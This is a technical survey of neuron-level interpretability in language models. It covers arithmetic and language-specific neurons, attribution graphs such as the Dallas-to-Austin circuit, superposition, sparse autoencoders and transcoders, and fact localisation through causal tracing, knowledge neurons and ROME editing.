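The neuron sets that Nikankin and colleagues found for the four operations had an average Jaccard index of 0.54, which they considered low enough to treat the operations as separate circuits. For two sets of 3,200 neurons, that index means about 70% of each set is also in the other. Li and Subramani found much less overlap between most of their tasks, so related calculations may share many neurons even when unrelated tasks share few.

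Heuristic neurons could explain why Li and Subramani found so little reuse on addition. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 can have a large average effect, but a 50% counting threshold excludes it unless at least half the prompts have such results. Reuse would then be low even if every score were exact. Neither study checked whether the neurons that change from prompt to prompt are heuristic neurons. The two studies also used different models, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that tokenize each digit separately may work differently.

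Later results fit the explanation without confirming it. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found that reuse on addition was 4% for neurons and 41% for sparse autoencoder features. The features may capture what different neurons have in common, but the feature circuits were also much smaller, because the researchers kept only the top 10% of the features that differed between the clean and corrupted prompts. Rai and colleagues tested five pairs of addition variants in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The component circuits transferred both ways in three pairs and one way in the other two, so the components seem fairly stable even if the neurons inside them change.

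In another account, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain addition through periodic features, which repeat at regular intervals along the number line. Nikankin and colleagues consider this only part of the mechanism, since they also found neurons for ranges and digit patterns, and Zhou and colleagues studied models fine-tuned on arithmetic. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a neuron that responds to a particular remainder is periodic. Many of the separate heuristics may still be parts of a single algorithm that uses periodic features.

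### Language-specific neurons

Studies of multilingual models also need to combine scores across prompts, because they look for neurons that matter for a whole language. One method, LAPE, compares how often a neuron is active on text in each language. *CRANE* criticises such methods because a neuron can be active mainly on Vietnamese text without the model needing it for Vietnamese. Its alternative uses relevance scores to choose candidates and then masks them, setting their outputs to zero, to see which languages suffer. (It counts each column of an MLP weight matrix as a neuron, so its neurons are not all hidden units in the usual sense.)

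To choose candidates, CRANE uses the kurtosis of a neuron's relevance scores over many texts in a language. If $R$ is the score on one text, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, kurtosis is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(R-\mu)^4\bigr]}{\sigma^4}.$$

Kurtosis is high when a few texts have extreme relevance scores. A neuron that scores 10 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 98. A neuron that scores 9 on half the texts and 11 on the other half has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value, although its average score is 100 times as high. CRANE could therefore miss neurons that contribute strongly to every Vietnamese sentence.

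The table shows by how many percentage points masking lowered the accuracy of LLaMA 2 7B on one multiple-choice test in each language. Negative values are improvements. Each random set contains as many neurons as the corresponding CRANE set.

| Neurons masked | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRANE, English | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
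| CRANE, Vietnamese | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 |
| LAPE, English | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| LAPE, Chinese | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 0.3 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Random, English | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Random, Chinese | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Random, Vietnamese | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Masking the LAPE neurons hardly changed accuracy in any language, which supports CRANE's criticism. Masking CRANE's English and Vietnamese neurons lowered accuracy much more than masking random ones, so these neurons are causally important. They are less clearly language-specific, because masking the Vietnamese neurons lowered English accuracy almost as much as masking the English ones did. Masking CRANE's Chinese neurons lowered Chinese accuracy less than masking random neurons did.

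Applying Li and Subramani's specificity gap to CRANE's results gives 8.4 points for Vietnamese, 4.6 for English and −5.1 for Chinese. Even the Vietnamese result is hard to interpret, because the model's accuracy on the four-option test fell from 37.2% to 22.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy could hardly have fallen further, so the comparison with other languages is uneven.

CRANE scores its results with its own measure, LangSpec-F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the drop in accuracy in the target language divided by the sum of that drop and the largest drop in any other language. Recall is the drop in the target language divided by the original accuracy in that language. If a mask reduced accuracy to zero in three languages that started with equal accuracy, its precision would be 0.5 and its recall 1, for a score of 0.67. This is higher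 than any score CRANE reports, so a mask can score highly by causing general damage as well as by being specific to one language.

The clearest sign of specificity comes from the chat version of the same model, where masking the Vietnamese neurons found in the base model lowered accuracy by 12.0 points in Vietnamese, but by only 2.9 in English and 2.2 in Chinese. However, a neuron set can look specific on one kind of task and not on another. On open-ended questions, which another language model graded from 1 to 10, masking the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese grade from 7.0 to 4.9, while masking the English neurons lowered it to 3.2.

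These experiments don't show which layers matter most for a language. CRANE normalises kurtosis within each layer before applying its threshold, so a neuron qualifies by standing out from others in its own layer. The number of selected neurons in a layer is therefore weak evidence of that layer's importance relative to others. To measure a layer's importance, one could mask the selected neurons one layer at a time and compare the damage with that from masking random neurons in the same layer.

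Even then, two languages could have similar layer profiles for different reasons. On the name task, Franco found that models reused components across languages, but that the signals passing between those components were often specific to one language.

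## Tracing neurons across layers and saying what they do

A ranked list of neurons, even one that is stable across prompts, doesn't show how the neurons affect each other. Suppose neuron A in layer 5 writes to the residual stream along a direction that has no direct effect on the answer's logit. Neuron B in layer 20 activates only when that direction is present, and then adds 3 to the logit. B scores 3 and A scores 0 when ranked by direct effect, but both score 3 when ranked by ablation effect, because removing either one removes B's contribution. Neither ranking shows that A affects the answer only through B. Explaining the mechanism requires finding which neurons activate which others and what each one responds to.

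### Value neurons and query neurons

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, work backwards from a model's answer. They first find the neurons that contribute directly to it, called value neurons, and then the earlier neurons that activate those, called query neurons. They tested GPT2-large and Llama-7B on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. Their "neurons" include units inside attention heads, 128 per head in Llama-7B. Like an MLP neuron, each has a fixed output vector and an activation that varies with the prompt.

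A value neuron's score is the increase in the log-probability of the target token $t$ when the neuron's output joins the stream:

$$\text{score}_u = \log p(t \mid r + h_u w_u) - \log p(t \mid r).$$

Here $r$ is the stream vector that the block adds its output to, and $p$ is the probability from applying the unembedding and softmax at that depth, as in the logit lens. Replacing $h_u w_u$ with the output of a whole attention part or MLP block gives a layer score in the same units.

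Log-probability spreads credit over more layers than raw probability does. If one layer raises the answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 and the next raises it to 0.1, each adds 2.3 to the log-probability, but the first adds only 0.009 to the raw probability while the second adds 0.09. In Llama-7B, the top neurons by raw probability were all in layers 23 to 31, while the top neurons by log-probability were in layers 17 to 31.

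Yu and Ananiadou compared their log-probability score with seven others by zeroing the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons for each question. In Llama-7B, the answer's average probability fell from 21.5% to 9.2% with their score and to 10.0% with the raw-probability score. Zeroing the ten most active neurons raised it to 22.9%, so activation alone is a poor guide to what a neuron contributes. All eight methods use only the forward pass, and Yu and Ananiadou acknowledge that they still need to compare their score with gradient-based and causal methods.

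The same formula applies to layers and neurons, so the Llama-7B results show how closely the layer and neuron totals agree. The table covers only MLP blocks.

| Sum of scores | Language | Capital | Country | Colour | Number | Month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP blocks | 1.74 | 4.30 | 2.90 | 4.02 | 5.60 | 3.05 |
| All MLP neurons | 2.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| Neurons with positive scores | 77.4 | 77.6 | 69.8 | 90.6 | 71.6 | 69.1 |
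| Top 100 neurons | 6.4 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

The neuron total ranges from 8% below the layer total to 44% above it. Log-probability is not linear, so an exact match would be a coincidence. Yu and Ananiadou say that the top 100 neurons have a similar total to all the neurons. This is true for numbers, but for languages the top 100 total more than twice as much. The match is also misleading, because negative scores nearly cancel positive scores that total about 70 to 90. For languages, the top 100 account for only 8% of the positive total.

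To find query neurons, the researchers use the value neuron's input weights $k_v$. Apart from normalisation, the input to the value neuron's nonlinearity is the dot product of $k_v$ with the stream. The stream is a sum of earlier outputs, so this dot product is also a sum, and an earlier neuron $q$ contributes

$$h_q\,(w_q \cdot k_v).$$

If $w_q \cdot k_v$ is 0.5 and the activation $h_q$ is 4, neuron $q$ adds 2 to the value neuron's input, even if $q$ has no direct effect on the answer.

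The search found a similar sequence in both models. Neurons in early and middle MLP blocks activate attention neurons in the upper half of the network, and these activate late MLP neurons that promote the answer. Some attention layers, such as 16, 18, 19 and 21 in Llama-7B, both contribute directly to the answer and activate later value neurons. A layer profile built from the value scores alone would miss the early steps. For every kind of answer, Llama's ten highest-scoring attention layers and MLP blocks were all in layer 16 or above, partly because the scores count only a layer's direct contribution to the answer.

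Ablation confirmed that both sets of neurons affect the answer. Zeroing 300 value neurons per question (200 in attention heads and 100 in MLP blocks) reduced the answer's probability by more than 99% in both models, while zeroing 300 random neurons reduced it by 0.14%. Zeroing 1,000 query neurons in the earlier MLP blocks reduced it by 95%, compared with 1.1% for random neurons.

The large effect of the query neurons doesn't prove that they work through the value neurons, since zeroing 1,000 important early neurons could disrupt much else. A more direct test would zero the query neurons and measure how far the value neurons' activations fall. Equally active neurons from the same layers would also be a stricter control than random ones. The evidence of specificity is better for attention heads. Zeroing the top 1% of heads for one kind of answer in Llama-7B cut the probability of that kind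 by 48.2% and of unrelated kinds by only 8.7%.

Query neurons also varied more between questions. In Llama-7B, on average 14.1% of the top 300 value neurons recurred in more than half the questions of one kind, but only about 5% of the top 300 query neurons did. Their meaning was harder to identify too. When Yu and Ananiadou multiplied value neurons' output vectors by the unembedding matrix, most gave related words, such as Chile, Nicaragua, Finland and other countries for one neuron in GPT2-large. Most query neurons gave nothing recognisable. This is unsurprising, since a query neuron's output only has to match the input weights of a later neuron, not the vectors for particular words.

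### One neuron per layer

A simpler way to describe a sequence is to pick one neuron from each layer, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did for image classifiers in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*. They had ranked single neurons by importance and found that the top neurons were distributed across layers in almost opposite ways in two 12-layer models with nearly identical structure, both fine-tuned on the same images. The models differed mainly in their pretraining.

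Their method starts at the first layer and keeps adding the neuron that most increases a joint score. For neurons with activations $h_1, \dots, h_N$ and output $F$, the score is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} h_n \int_0^1 \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F(\alpha h_1, \dots, \alpha h_N)}{\partial h_l}\, d\alpha.$$

The joint score multiplies every activation by every neuron's gradient, whereas ordinary integrated gradients pairs each activation only with its own neuron's gradient. Suppose two neurons have activations of 2 and 3, and the output equals the first activation. Integrated gradients would give a total of 2, which is how much the output changes when both activations are scaled up from zero. The joint score is (2 + 3) × (1 + 0) = 5. The second neuron adds 3 to this score despite having no effect on the output, so the method can favour neurons that are merely very active.

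Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that every layer should have at least one significant neuron to carry information forward. But in a transformer, the residual stream carries information past a block even if the block contributes nothing. The joint score also doesn't measure whether one neuron in the path activates the next. The path is a set of neurons chosen for their combined score and ordered only by layer.

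### Edges between neurons

An attribution graph gives each connection its own weight. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the chosen neurons and the output logits. Arora and colleagues calculate the edges with RelP, which freezes the model's nonlinear steps at their values on the prompt. The edge from a source neuron $s$ to a later target neuron $t$ is the part of the target's activation that came from the source:

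$$e_{s\to t} = h_s\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_s}.$$

To express this as a share of the output, they divide by the target's activation and multiply by the target's own score $R_t$:

$$\text{flow}_{s\to t} = \frac{e_{s\to t}}{h_t}\,R_t.$$

If the target has an activation of 4 and contributes 2 to the output, a source that supplies 1 of the 4 has a flow of 0.5. If the target instead lowers the output by 2, the same edge has a flow of −0.5, because the source helps activate the target.

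If an edge includes paths through other neurons, the same contribution can be counted twice. Suppose $s$ adds 1 to $t$ directly and also activates an intermediate neuron that adds another 1, giving $t$ an activation of 2. If the edge from $s$ includes both routes, its weight is 2, and adding the intermediate neuron's edge of 1 gives a total of 3. Arora and colleagues avoid this by blocking gradients through the MLP blocks between source and target, so that both edges have a weight of 1 and sum to 2. In a model without MLP biases, the edges from all earlier neurons and token embeddings then add up to the target's activation.

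Blocking these gradients also gave better circuits. On the subject–verb agreement sentences, the researchers started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and kept only the strongest edges. With about 100,000 edges, the circuit was over 80% faithful. At every size, circuits built this way did better than those built from total effects or integrated gradients. But a graph with 100,000 edges is too large to read, so interpreting one depends on grouping its neurons.

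### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues applied the method to 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. To answer "Austin" by reasoning, the model has to go from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. They traced the sum of the five highest logits and kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of that sum.

For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. The researchers read automatically generated descriptions of them, picked 23 neurons with clear meanings, and sorted those into six groups.

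| Group | Number of neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31 |

A layer profile could not have shown this structure. Layer 21 has neurons in three groups (State, Texas, and Say a capital), which a single layer score would add together, and the Capital group extends from layer 3 to layer 20. Direct effects would emphasise the Say Austin neurons in the last two layers, but the graph's edges connect these neurons to ones in the first few layers that detect "Dallas" and "capital". The graph therefore turns a list of layer contributions into a rough sequence in which the early layers identify the city and what the question asks for, Texas neurons become active, and later neurons favour capital cities in general and then Austin.

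To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. This could change the model's top answer for every group except State, and the changes fitted the groups' labels. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. These results are better evidence of what a group can do than of how much it normally contributes, because the researchers chose one multiplier per group and a multiplier of −4 would push activations far outside their normal range.

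A gentler experiment scaled one "Say a capital" neuron in layer 23 by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. On most questions, this switched the model's top answer between the capital and the state. The model must therefore have the state's name available as an alternative when it answers. The neuron can't store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, since it has the same output vector when the answer is Sacramento. It more likely favours capital cities over states, while other neurons or attention heads supply the particular city.

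The six groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model in 2025, using learned features instead of neurons. The agreement is encouraging, but Arora and colleagues already knew those categories when they chose the 23 neurons. The other 234 neurons that passed the same threshold are not in the diagram.

### Grouping neurons automatically

*ADAG* removes this manual choice by grouping neurons according to what activates them and what they promote. For each neuron, it calculates how much each prompt token contributed to the activation and how much the neuron contributed to each of the top logits. It compares two neurons' input and output contributions separately using cosine similarity, sets negative similarities to zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two results. Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 get a combined score of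 0.18. If their output contributions point in opposite directions, the score is zero, which helps keep neurons with opposing effects out of the same group.

The method sorted the neurons from all 50 questions into 64 groups, which a language model then labelled. On one question, the model under study gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% when unaltered. Zeroing the group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%. Zeroing the "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Zeroing any of the other 23 groups tested on this question left "Austin" at 87.9% or higher, though some of those groups may still matter if they duplicate each other.

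The capital group worked the same way on other questions. Zeroing it gave "California" instead of "Sacramento", and raised "Georgia" to 96.5% on a question whose answer was "Atlanta". The model seems to have wrongly preferred "Georgia" before any group was zeroed, since zeroing groups with little effect left "Georgia" at about 63% and "Atlanta" at 34%. Zeroing a group labelled "state name bias" put "Atlanta" ahead, at 43.6% to 34.0% for "Georgia", so the groups help explain this error as well as correct answers.

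*ADAG* also tests a less artificial case, a prompt that sometimes led the model to give dangerous advice about taking pills. Without intervention, 28% of 50 responses were harmful. Zeroing a group of 13 neurons that respond to "pills" raised this to 88%, so the group normally seems to encourage a safe response. Doubling the activations of 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous" raised the harmful share to 90%. Zeroing the "pills" group also raised the share of incoherent responses from 5% to 21%, so part of its effect may come from general disruption. However, across variants of the prompt, the rate of harmful advice correlated at −0.70 with the "pills" group's contribution and at +0.71 with the "ridiculous" group's, which is evidence that both groups influence the model's advice without intervention too.

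### Neurons that respond to distant text

Researchers usually describe a neuron by collecting the passages that activate it most and looking for what they have in common near the active token. This works only if the nearby text explains the activation. To test this, *ADAG* took 128 random MLP neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found 20 passages that most strongly activated each one. It then calculated how much of the activation came from the eight preceding tokens. Those tokens explained most of the activation only in the first three layers, and less and less of it in later layers.

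For example, a neuron might activate strongly on "Answer:" in every top passage because the word "capital" appears 20 tokens earlier. Someone who looked only at the active token and its neighbours would describe it as a neuron for answers. Tracing the activation back to "capital" would correct this description.

In later layers, most of a neuron's activation traces back to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. *ADAG* excludes this token because attention heads often attend to it regardless of what the text contains. The remaining scores show which words matter relative to each other, but they may account for less than half of the activation.

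Outputs are also non-local, especially in early layers, where the strongest contributor to a prediction is often at an earlier token. Summing a layer's contributions over all positions hides this. For example, if an early layer contributes +2 to "Austin" through its neurons at "Dallas" and −2 through its neurons at "Answer:", its total is zero even though it has an important effect at both positions. A grid of scores by layer and token position keeps these contributions separate, and it needs no extra computation because RelP already scores each neuron at each position.

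### What a description can miss

The descriptions in the Dallas experiment came from an automatic method that Choi and colleagues published in 2024. One language model proposes 20 descriptions of a neuron, and another uses each description to predict the neuron's activations on sample text. The method keeps the description that leads to the most accurate predictions.

A good description of a neuron's usual activity may still omit its role in a particular task. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 addition problems and found, for every digit, at least one neuron that contributes only when the sum ends in that digit. If one problem is picked at random from those with sums ending in 1 and another from the rest, the contribution of one neuron in layer 21 is higher for the first problem in 99.9% of cases. This neuron's automatic description mentions the word "and" before lists. Another neuron, which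 contributes when the sum ends in 7, has a description about years such as 2017 and 1797 in discussions of American history.

These neurons are probably not due to chance, because when the researchers searched for remainders after division by other numbers from 2 to 9, they found clear cases almost only for 2 and 5, which divide 10. The descriptions probably miss the pattern because addition problems are rare in the text used to write them. Examples from the task itself would be a better source, but the descriptions would then cover only what the neuron does in that task.

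The sign of the activation matters too, because neurons in gated MLPs can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. In the agreement circuit, one neuron in layer 30 is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Arora and colleagues describe the two signs separately, because a single label would combine two kinds of text that push the neuron's output in opposite directions.

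*ADAG* compared a language model's descriptions of the groups in the Dallas circuit with those of one human expert. Another language model predicted contributions from each description, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real contributions. The first model and the expert did about equally well at describing what activates a group (0.77 and 0.78), but the model did better at describing what a group promotes (0.81, against 0.65 for the expert). The predicting model may favour another model's wording, so this higher score doesn't necessarily mean that people would find the automatic descriptions more useful.

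### Superposition

Some neurons may have no simple description because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons could exist because a network needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons. The superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues studied in small networks in 2022, is that each concept has its own pattern across many neurons and these patterns overlap.

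With two neurons and three concepts, the patterns could be:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can detect a concept by taking the dot product of the activations with the concept's pattern. If only B is present, the result is 1 for B and −0.5 for A and C, so the layer can identify B by ignoring negative results. If B and C occur together, their patterns add up to (−1, 0), and the result for each is only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

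Neuron 1 contributes to all three concepts. Zeroing it removes A completely and lowers the results for B and C from 1 to 0.75. Ablating it on any prompt that involves one of these concepts would show that it matters, but no single concept describes it. Because a neuron can have a high causal score without a good description, or the reverse, the two are separate kinds of evidence.

However, a strange description doesn't prove superposition. In the Dallas circuit, one of the Say Austin neurons is described as responding to words ending in "un", and one of the Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston. The first could be polysemantic, or its description could be inaccurate. The second could respond to large cities in Texas. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a wide range of examples, including ones that activate the neuron weakly, because the examples that activate it most strongly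 may all come from one of its uses.

### Do other units still add up?

Researchers replace neurons with other units mainly because of superposition, hoping that each new unit will represent a single concept. These units can still explain a layer's score only if their contributions add up to the block's output.

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a vector, such as the output of an MLP block, from a larger set of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. With feature activations $f_i$, feature vectors $v_i$ and a bias $b$,

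$$m = \sum_i f_i\, v_i + b + \varepsilon.$$

The error $\varepsilon$ is whatever the features fail to reconstruct. It also contributes to the answer's logit, separately from any feature. This contribution can be tiny, as in the earlier comparison of "bug" with "insect", but a good overall reconstruction doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a block's output has length 10, with a component of 1 along the answer direction. Features that reproduce everything except this component leave an error with only 1% of the squared length, yet they account for none of the block's contribution to the answer.

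Arora and colleagues added the error to their sparse autoencoder circuits as an extra unit whenever its score was high enough. Some of those circuits could therefore include a part that nobody can interpret, which makes it more impressive that neuron circuits were about as small. Learned features can also be hard to interpret because one concept may split into several features, or a specific feature may take over some cases that a general one should cover.

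Transcoders learn to predict a block's output from its input, so they replace the block's computation instead of only describing its result. This makes connections between features easier to trace, because the path between them no longer passes through the block's nonlinearity. The equation for the output has the same form, with the same kind of error. In cross-layer transcoders, which Lindsey and colleagues used for their version of the Dallas circuit, a feature can write to several later layers. The output attributed to one layer then includes contributions from features in earlier layers, so the layer's score can no longer be divided among only its own units.

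Singular directions avoid the error because they come from the model's own weights. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, use singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part detects one input direction and writes along one output direction. They append a constant 1 to the activations so that the bias becomes part of the matrix. If $\tilde h$ is the extended vector, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the input and output directions, and $s_i$ is the strength of each part, the MLP block's output is

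$$m = \sum_i (\tilde h \cdot a_i)\, s_i\, b_i.$$

This sum is exact, so the block's direct score can be split among the parts, just as it can among neurons. *Beyond Components* learns a mask for each direction. When a mask removes part of a direction's contribution, the method replaces it with the corresponding amount from a corrupted prompt. The only exception is the matrix that sets a head's attention weights, where the method doesn't replace what the mask removes.

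Singular directions aren't necessarily meaningful just because their contributions add up exactly. They are always at right angles, and an MLP block in GPT-2 small can have no more than 768 of them, compared with 3,072 neurons. If the model stores more than 768 concepts in superposition, they can't each have their own singular direction. The decomposition also treats the down-projection on its own, so its input directions mix neurons and lose the link between individual neurons and the nonlinearity. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi acknowledge that some directions remain hard to interpret.

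Grouping neurons preserves the exact sum as long as every neuron belongs to exactly one group. Applying a threshold breaks this, but less seriously than a reconstruction error does, because the neurons left out of the Dallas graph still have scores. One can therefore calculate their combined contribution and see which layers it comes from.

| Unit | Do contributions add up to the MLP block's output? | What is left over |
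|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | Yes, with the bias | Nothing |
| Neuron groups | Yes, if the groups cover every neuron | Neurons below the threshold, whose scores are known |
| Singular directions | Yes | Nothing |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Only with the error | A vector that belongs to no feature |
| Transcoder features | Only with the error | A vector that belongs to no feature |

The groups in the Dallas circuit span many layers, so relating them to layer scores means splitting each group by layer. In a table with a row for each group and a column for each layer, direct-effect scores sum to the group's total across each row and to the MLP block's total down each column. RelP scores can't be summed over the whole table because they count shared paths more than once.

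### The case for and against neurons

The best argument for neurons is that they are part of the model, so they require no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. They stay the same units throughout a training run, whereas learned features may need retraining at each stage. Arora and colleagues also point out that recent circuit studies rarely tested neurons as a baseline, so it is unclear how much learned features improve on them. The researchers suggest, but have not directly tested, that newer architectures may make neurons easier to use. Gated MLPs may let a model represent more concepts without making activations less sparse, and mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their MLP blocks.

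The main objection is the number of neurons. One short question about Dallas involved 257 neurons above the threshold, which Arora and colleagues accept is too many for a person to interpret easily. Automatic grouping helps, but a person still has to choose the number of groups. Neurons also recur less across prompts than learned features do, at least in Li and Subramani's results on addition. If different neurons represent the same thing on different prompts, a feature that combines them would be a better unit for a general account.

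Neuron graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. RelP holds attention weights constant, so an edge can show that a head carried information from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the head attended to "Dallas". Replacing neurons with learned MLP features would not fix this.

Neurons are a better starting point than learned features for explaining a layer's score, because every part of the score belongs to some neuron. Grouping the neurons makes the result easier to read and keeps this property. Learned features are worth adding when the groups have no clear meaning, provided that the researcher reports how much of the layer's contribution to the answer is in the reconstruction error, and not only that the error is low on average.

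## Checking the account by editing the model: factual recall

If certain neurons in a certain layer supply "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", changing their weights should change the answer. Researchers have run this kind of test mostly on factual recall. To find where a model stores a fact, they use a layer-level method, causal tracing, and a neuron-level method, knowledge neurons. The two methods locate facts in different parts of the network, and edits also succeed in layers where neither method would locate the fact.

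### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which compares three runs of the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. The clean run records every activation and the probability of the right answer, "Seattle".
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), so the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about.
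3. The restoration run uses the same noise but puts back the clean activation at one layer and token position, and all later layers respond.

The indirect effect of the restored activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. The procedure is activation patching from a clean run into a corrupted one, so it measures a total effect.

The researchers averaged the results over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completes correctly. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss.

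To find which blocks supplied the fact, Meng and colleagues also restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single block had a negligible effect, so they restored windows of ten adjacent layers instead. At the last subject token, MLP windows recovered up to 6.6 points, with the peak for the window centred on layer 17, while attention windows recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

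In another test, Meng and colleagues restored the stream at the subject but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring higher layers still did. The MLP blocks in between must therefore turn information about the subject's name into something the later layers can use. The researchers proposed that middle MLP blocks retrieve facts at the last subject token and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of these middle blocks could store any given fact.

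The averages hide exceptions. On a prompt about Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not the last token of the name.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for single neurons in BERT base, which fills in a masked word, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___". They examined MLP neurons at the masked position only. Their score applies integrated gradients to one neuron at a time. If $P(\alpha h_u)$ is the probability of the right answer when neuron $u$ has $\alpha$ times its normal activation $h_u$, the score is

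$$h_u\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha h_u)}{\partial h_u}\,d\alpha.$$

This equals the drop in probability from zeroing that neuron alone. The researchers probably computed something slightly different, because 20 steps for each of 36,864 neurons would take 6.6 million backward passes over nine prompts, and they report an average of 13.3 seconds. Their code presumably scales many neurons together. If it scales a whole layer at once, the scores instead divide the effect of ablating that layer's MLP block among its neurons.

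For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons whose score was more than 20% of the highest. They then kept only those that passed this threshold on most paraphrases of the same fact, to discard neurons that respond to a particular wording. The required share started at 70%, and they adjusted it for each relation (such as "capital of") until facts had between two and five neurons on average.

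The method identified an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. This average reflects the target range set for the count, so it isn't evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing or doubling neurons chosen by activation alone had almost no effect. These are relative changes, so zeroing a fact's neurons would lower a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36, leaving most of it intact.

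### Facts or patterns?

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* found neurons that respond to shallow patterns, such as periods of time that end with the letter "a". *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) criticises inferring from this that MLP neurons store knowledge, a claim it calls ambitious. A neuron can raise the probability of "Dublin" because it responds to a pattern in the sentence, without storing the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital.

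Several of Dai and colleagues' results fit the pattern interpretation. The neurons for Dublin had an average activation of 6.36 on a sentence that calls it "the capital and largest city of Ireland", but 1.27 on one that calls it an iconic destination. These neurons might respond to any sentence about a capital. Pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations, so some of the neurons seem to correspond to a relation rather than a single fact.

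The researchers also found that the neurons were more active on texts that mention both Ireland and Dublin (0.485 on average over all facts) than on texts that mention only Ireland (0.019). But they masked the answer in the first set and random words in the second. A neuron that promotes city names would be active mainly when the missing word is a city, so it could produce the same result without storing any fact. Using prompts about other capitals as the control would show whether the neurons store the specific fact or promote city names in general.

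### Why the two methods disagree about location

| | Causal tracing | Knowledge neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL, 48 layers | BERT base, 12 layers |
| Unit | Stream vector, or ten adjacent blocks | Single MLP neuron |
| Positions examined | All | Masked word only |
| Intervention | Restores normal values in a damaged run | Scales a neuron up from zero |
| Main location | Middle layers, last subject token | Top layers |

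Much of the disagreement could come from which token positions each method examined. The knowledge-neuron search leaves out the subject's tokens, so it can't find the site that tracing found there. Both results could be correct if middle blocks retrieve information at the subject, attention moves it to the answer's position, and late neurons there make the right word more likely. Yu and Ananiadou found a similar division between query neurons and value neurons. But the two studies used different models, and neither examined single neurons at the subject, so this explanation remains untested.

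### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues tested their account with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the down-projection of one MLP block. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes a key $k_*$, the neurons' activations at the last subject token, averaged over 50 random contexts. It then searches for a block output $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the weights so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$.

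If $v$ is the block's old output for this key and $C$ is the average product of the neurons' activations with each other on Wikipedia text, each neuron's output vector becomes

$$w_u^{\text{new}} = w_u + g_u\,\frac{v_*-v}{g\cdot k_*}, \qquad g = C^{-1}k_*.$$

In a block with two neurons, suppose their activations for the Space Needle are 2 and 1, $C$ is the identity matrix, and the output has to rise by 5 in some direction. ROME adds 2 to the first neuron's output vector in that direction and 1 to the second's, so the output rises by 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. For a building with activations of 1 and −2, the additions cancel and the output stays the same. In general, $C$ steers the change away from combinations of neurons that are active on ordinary text.

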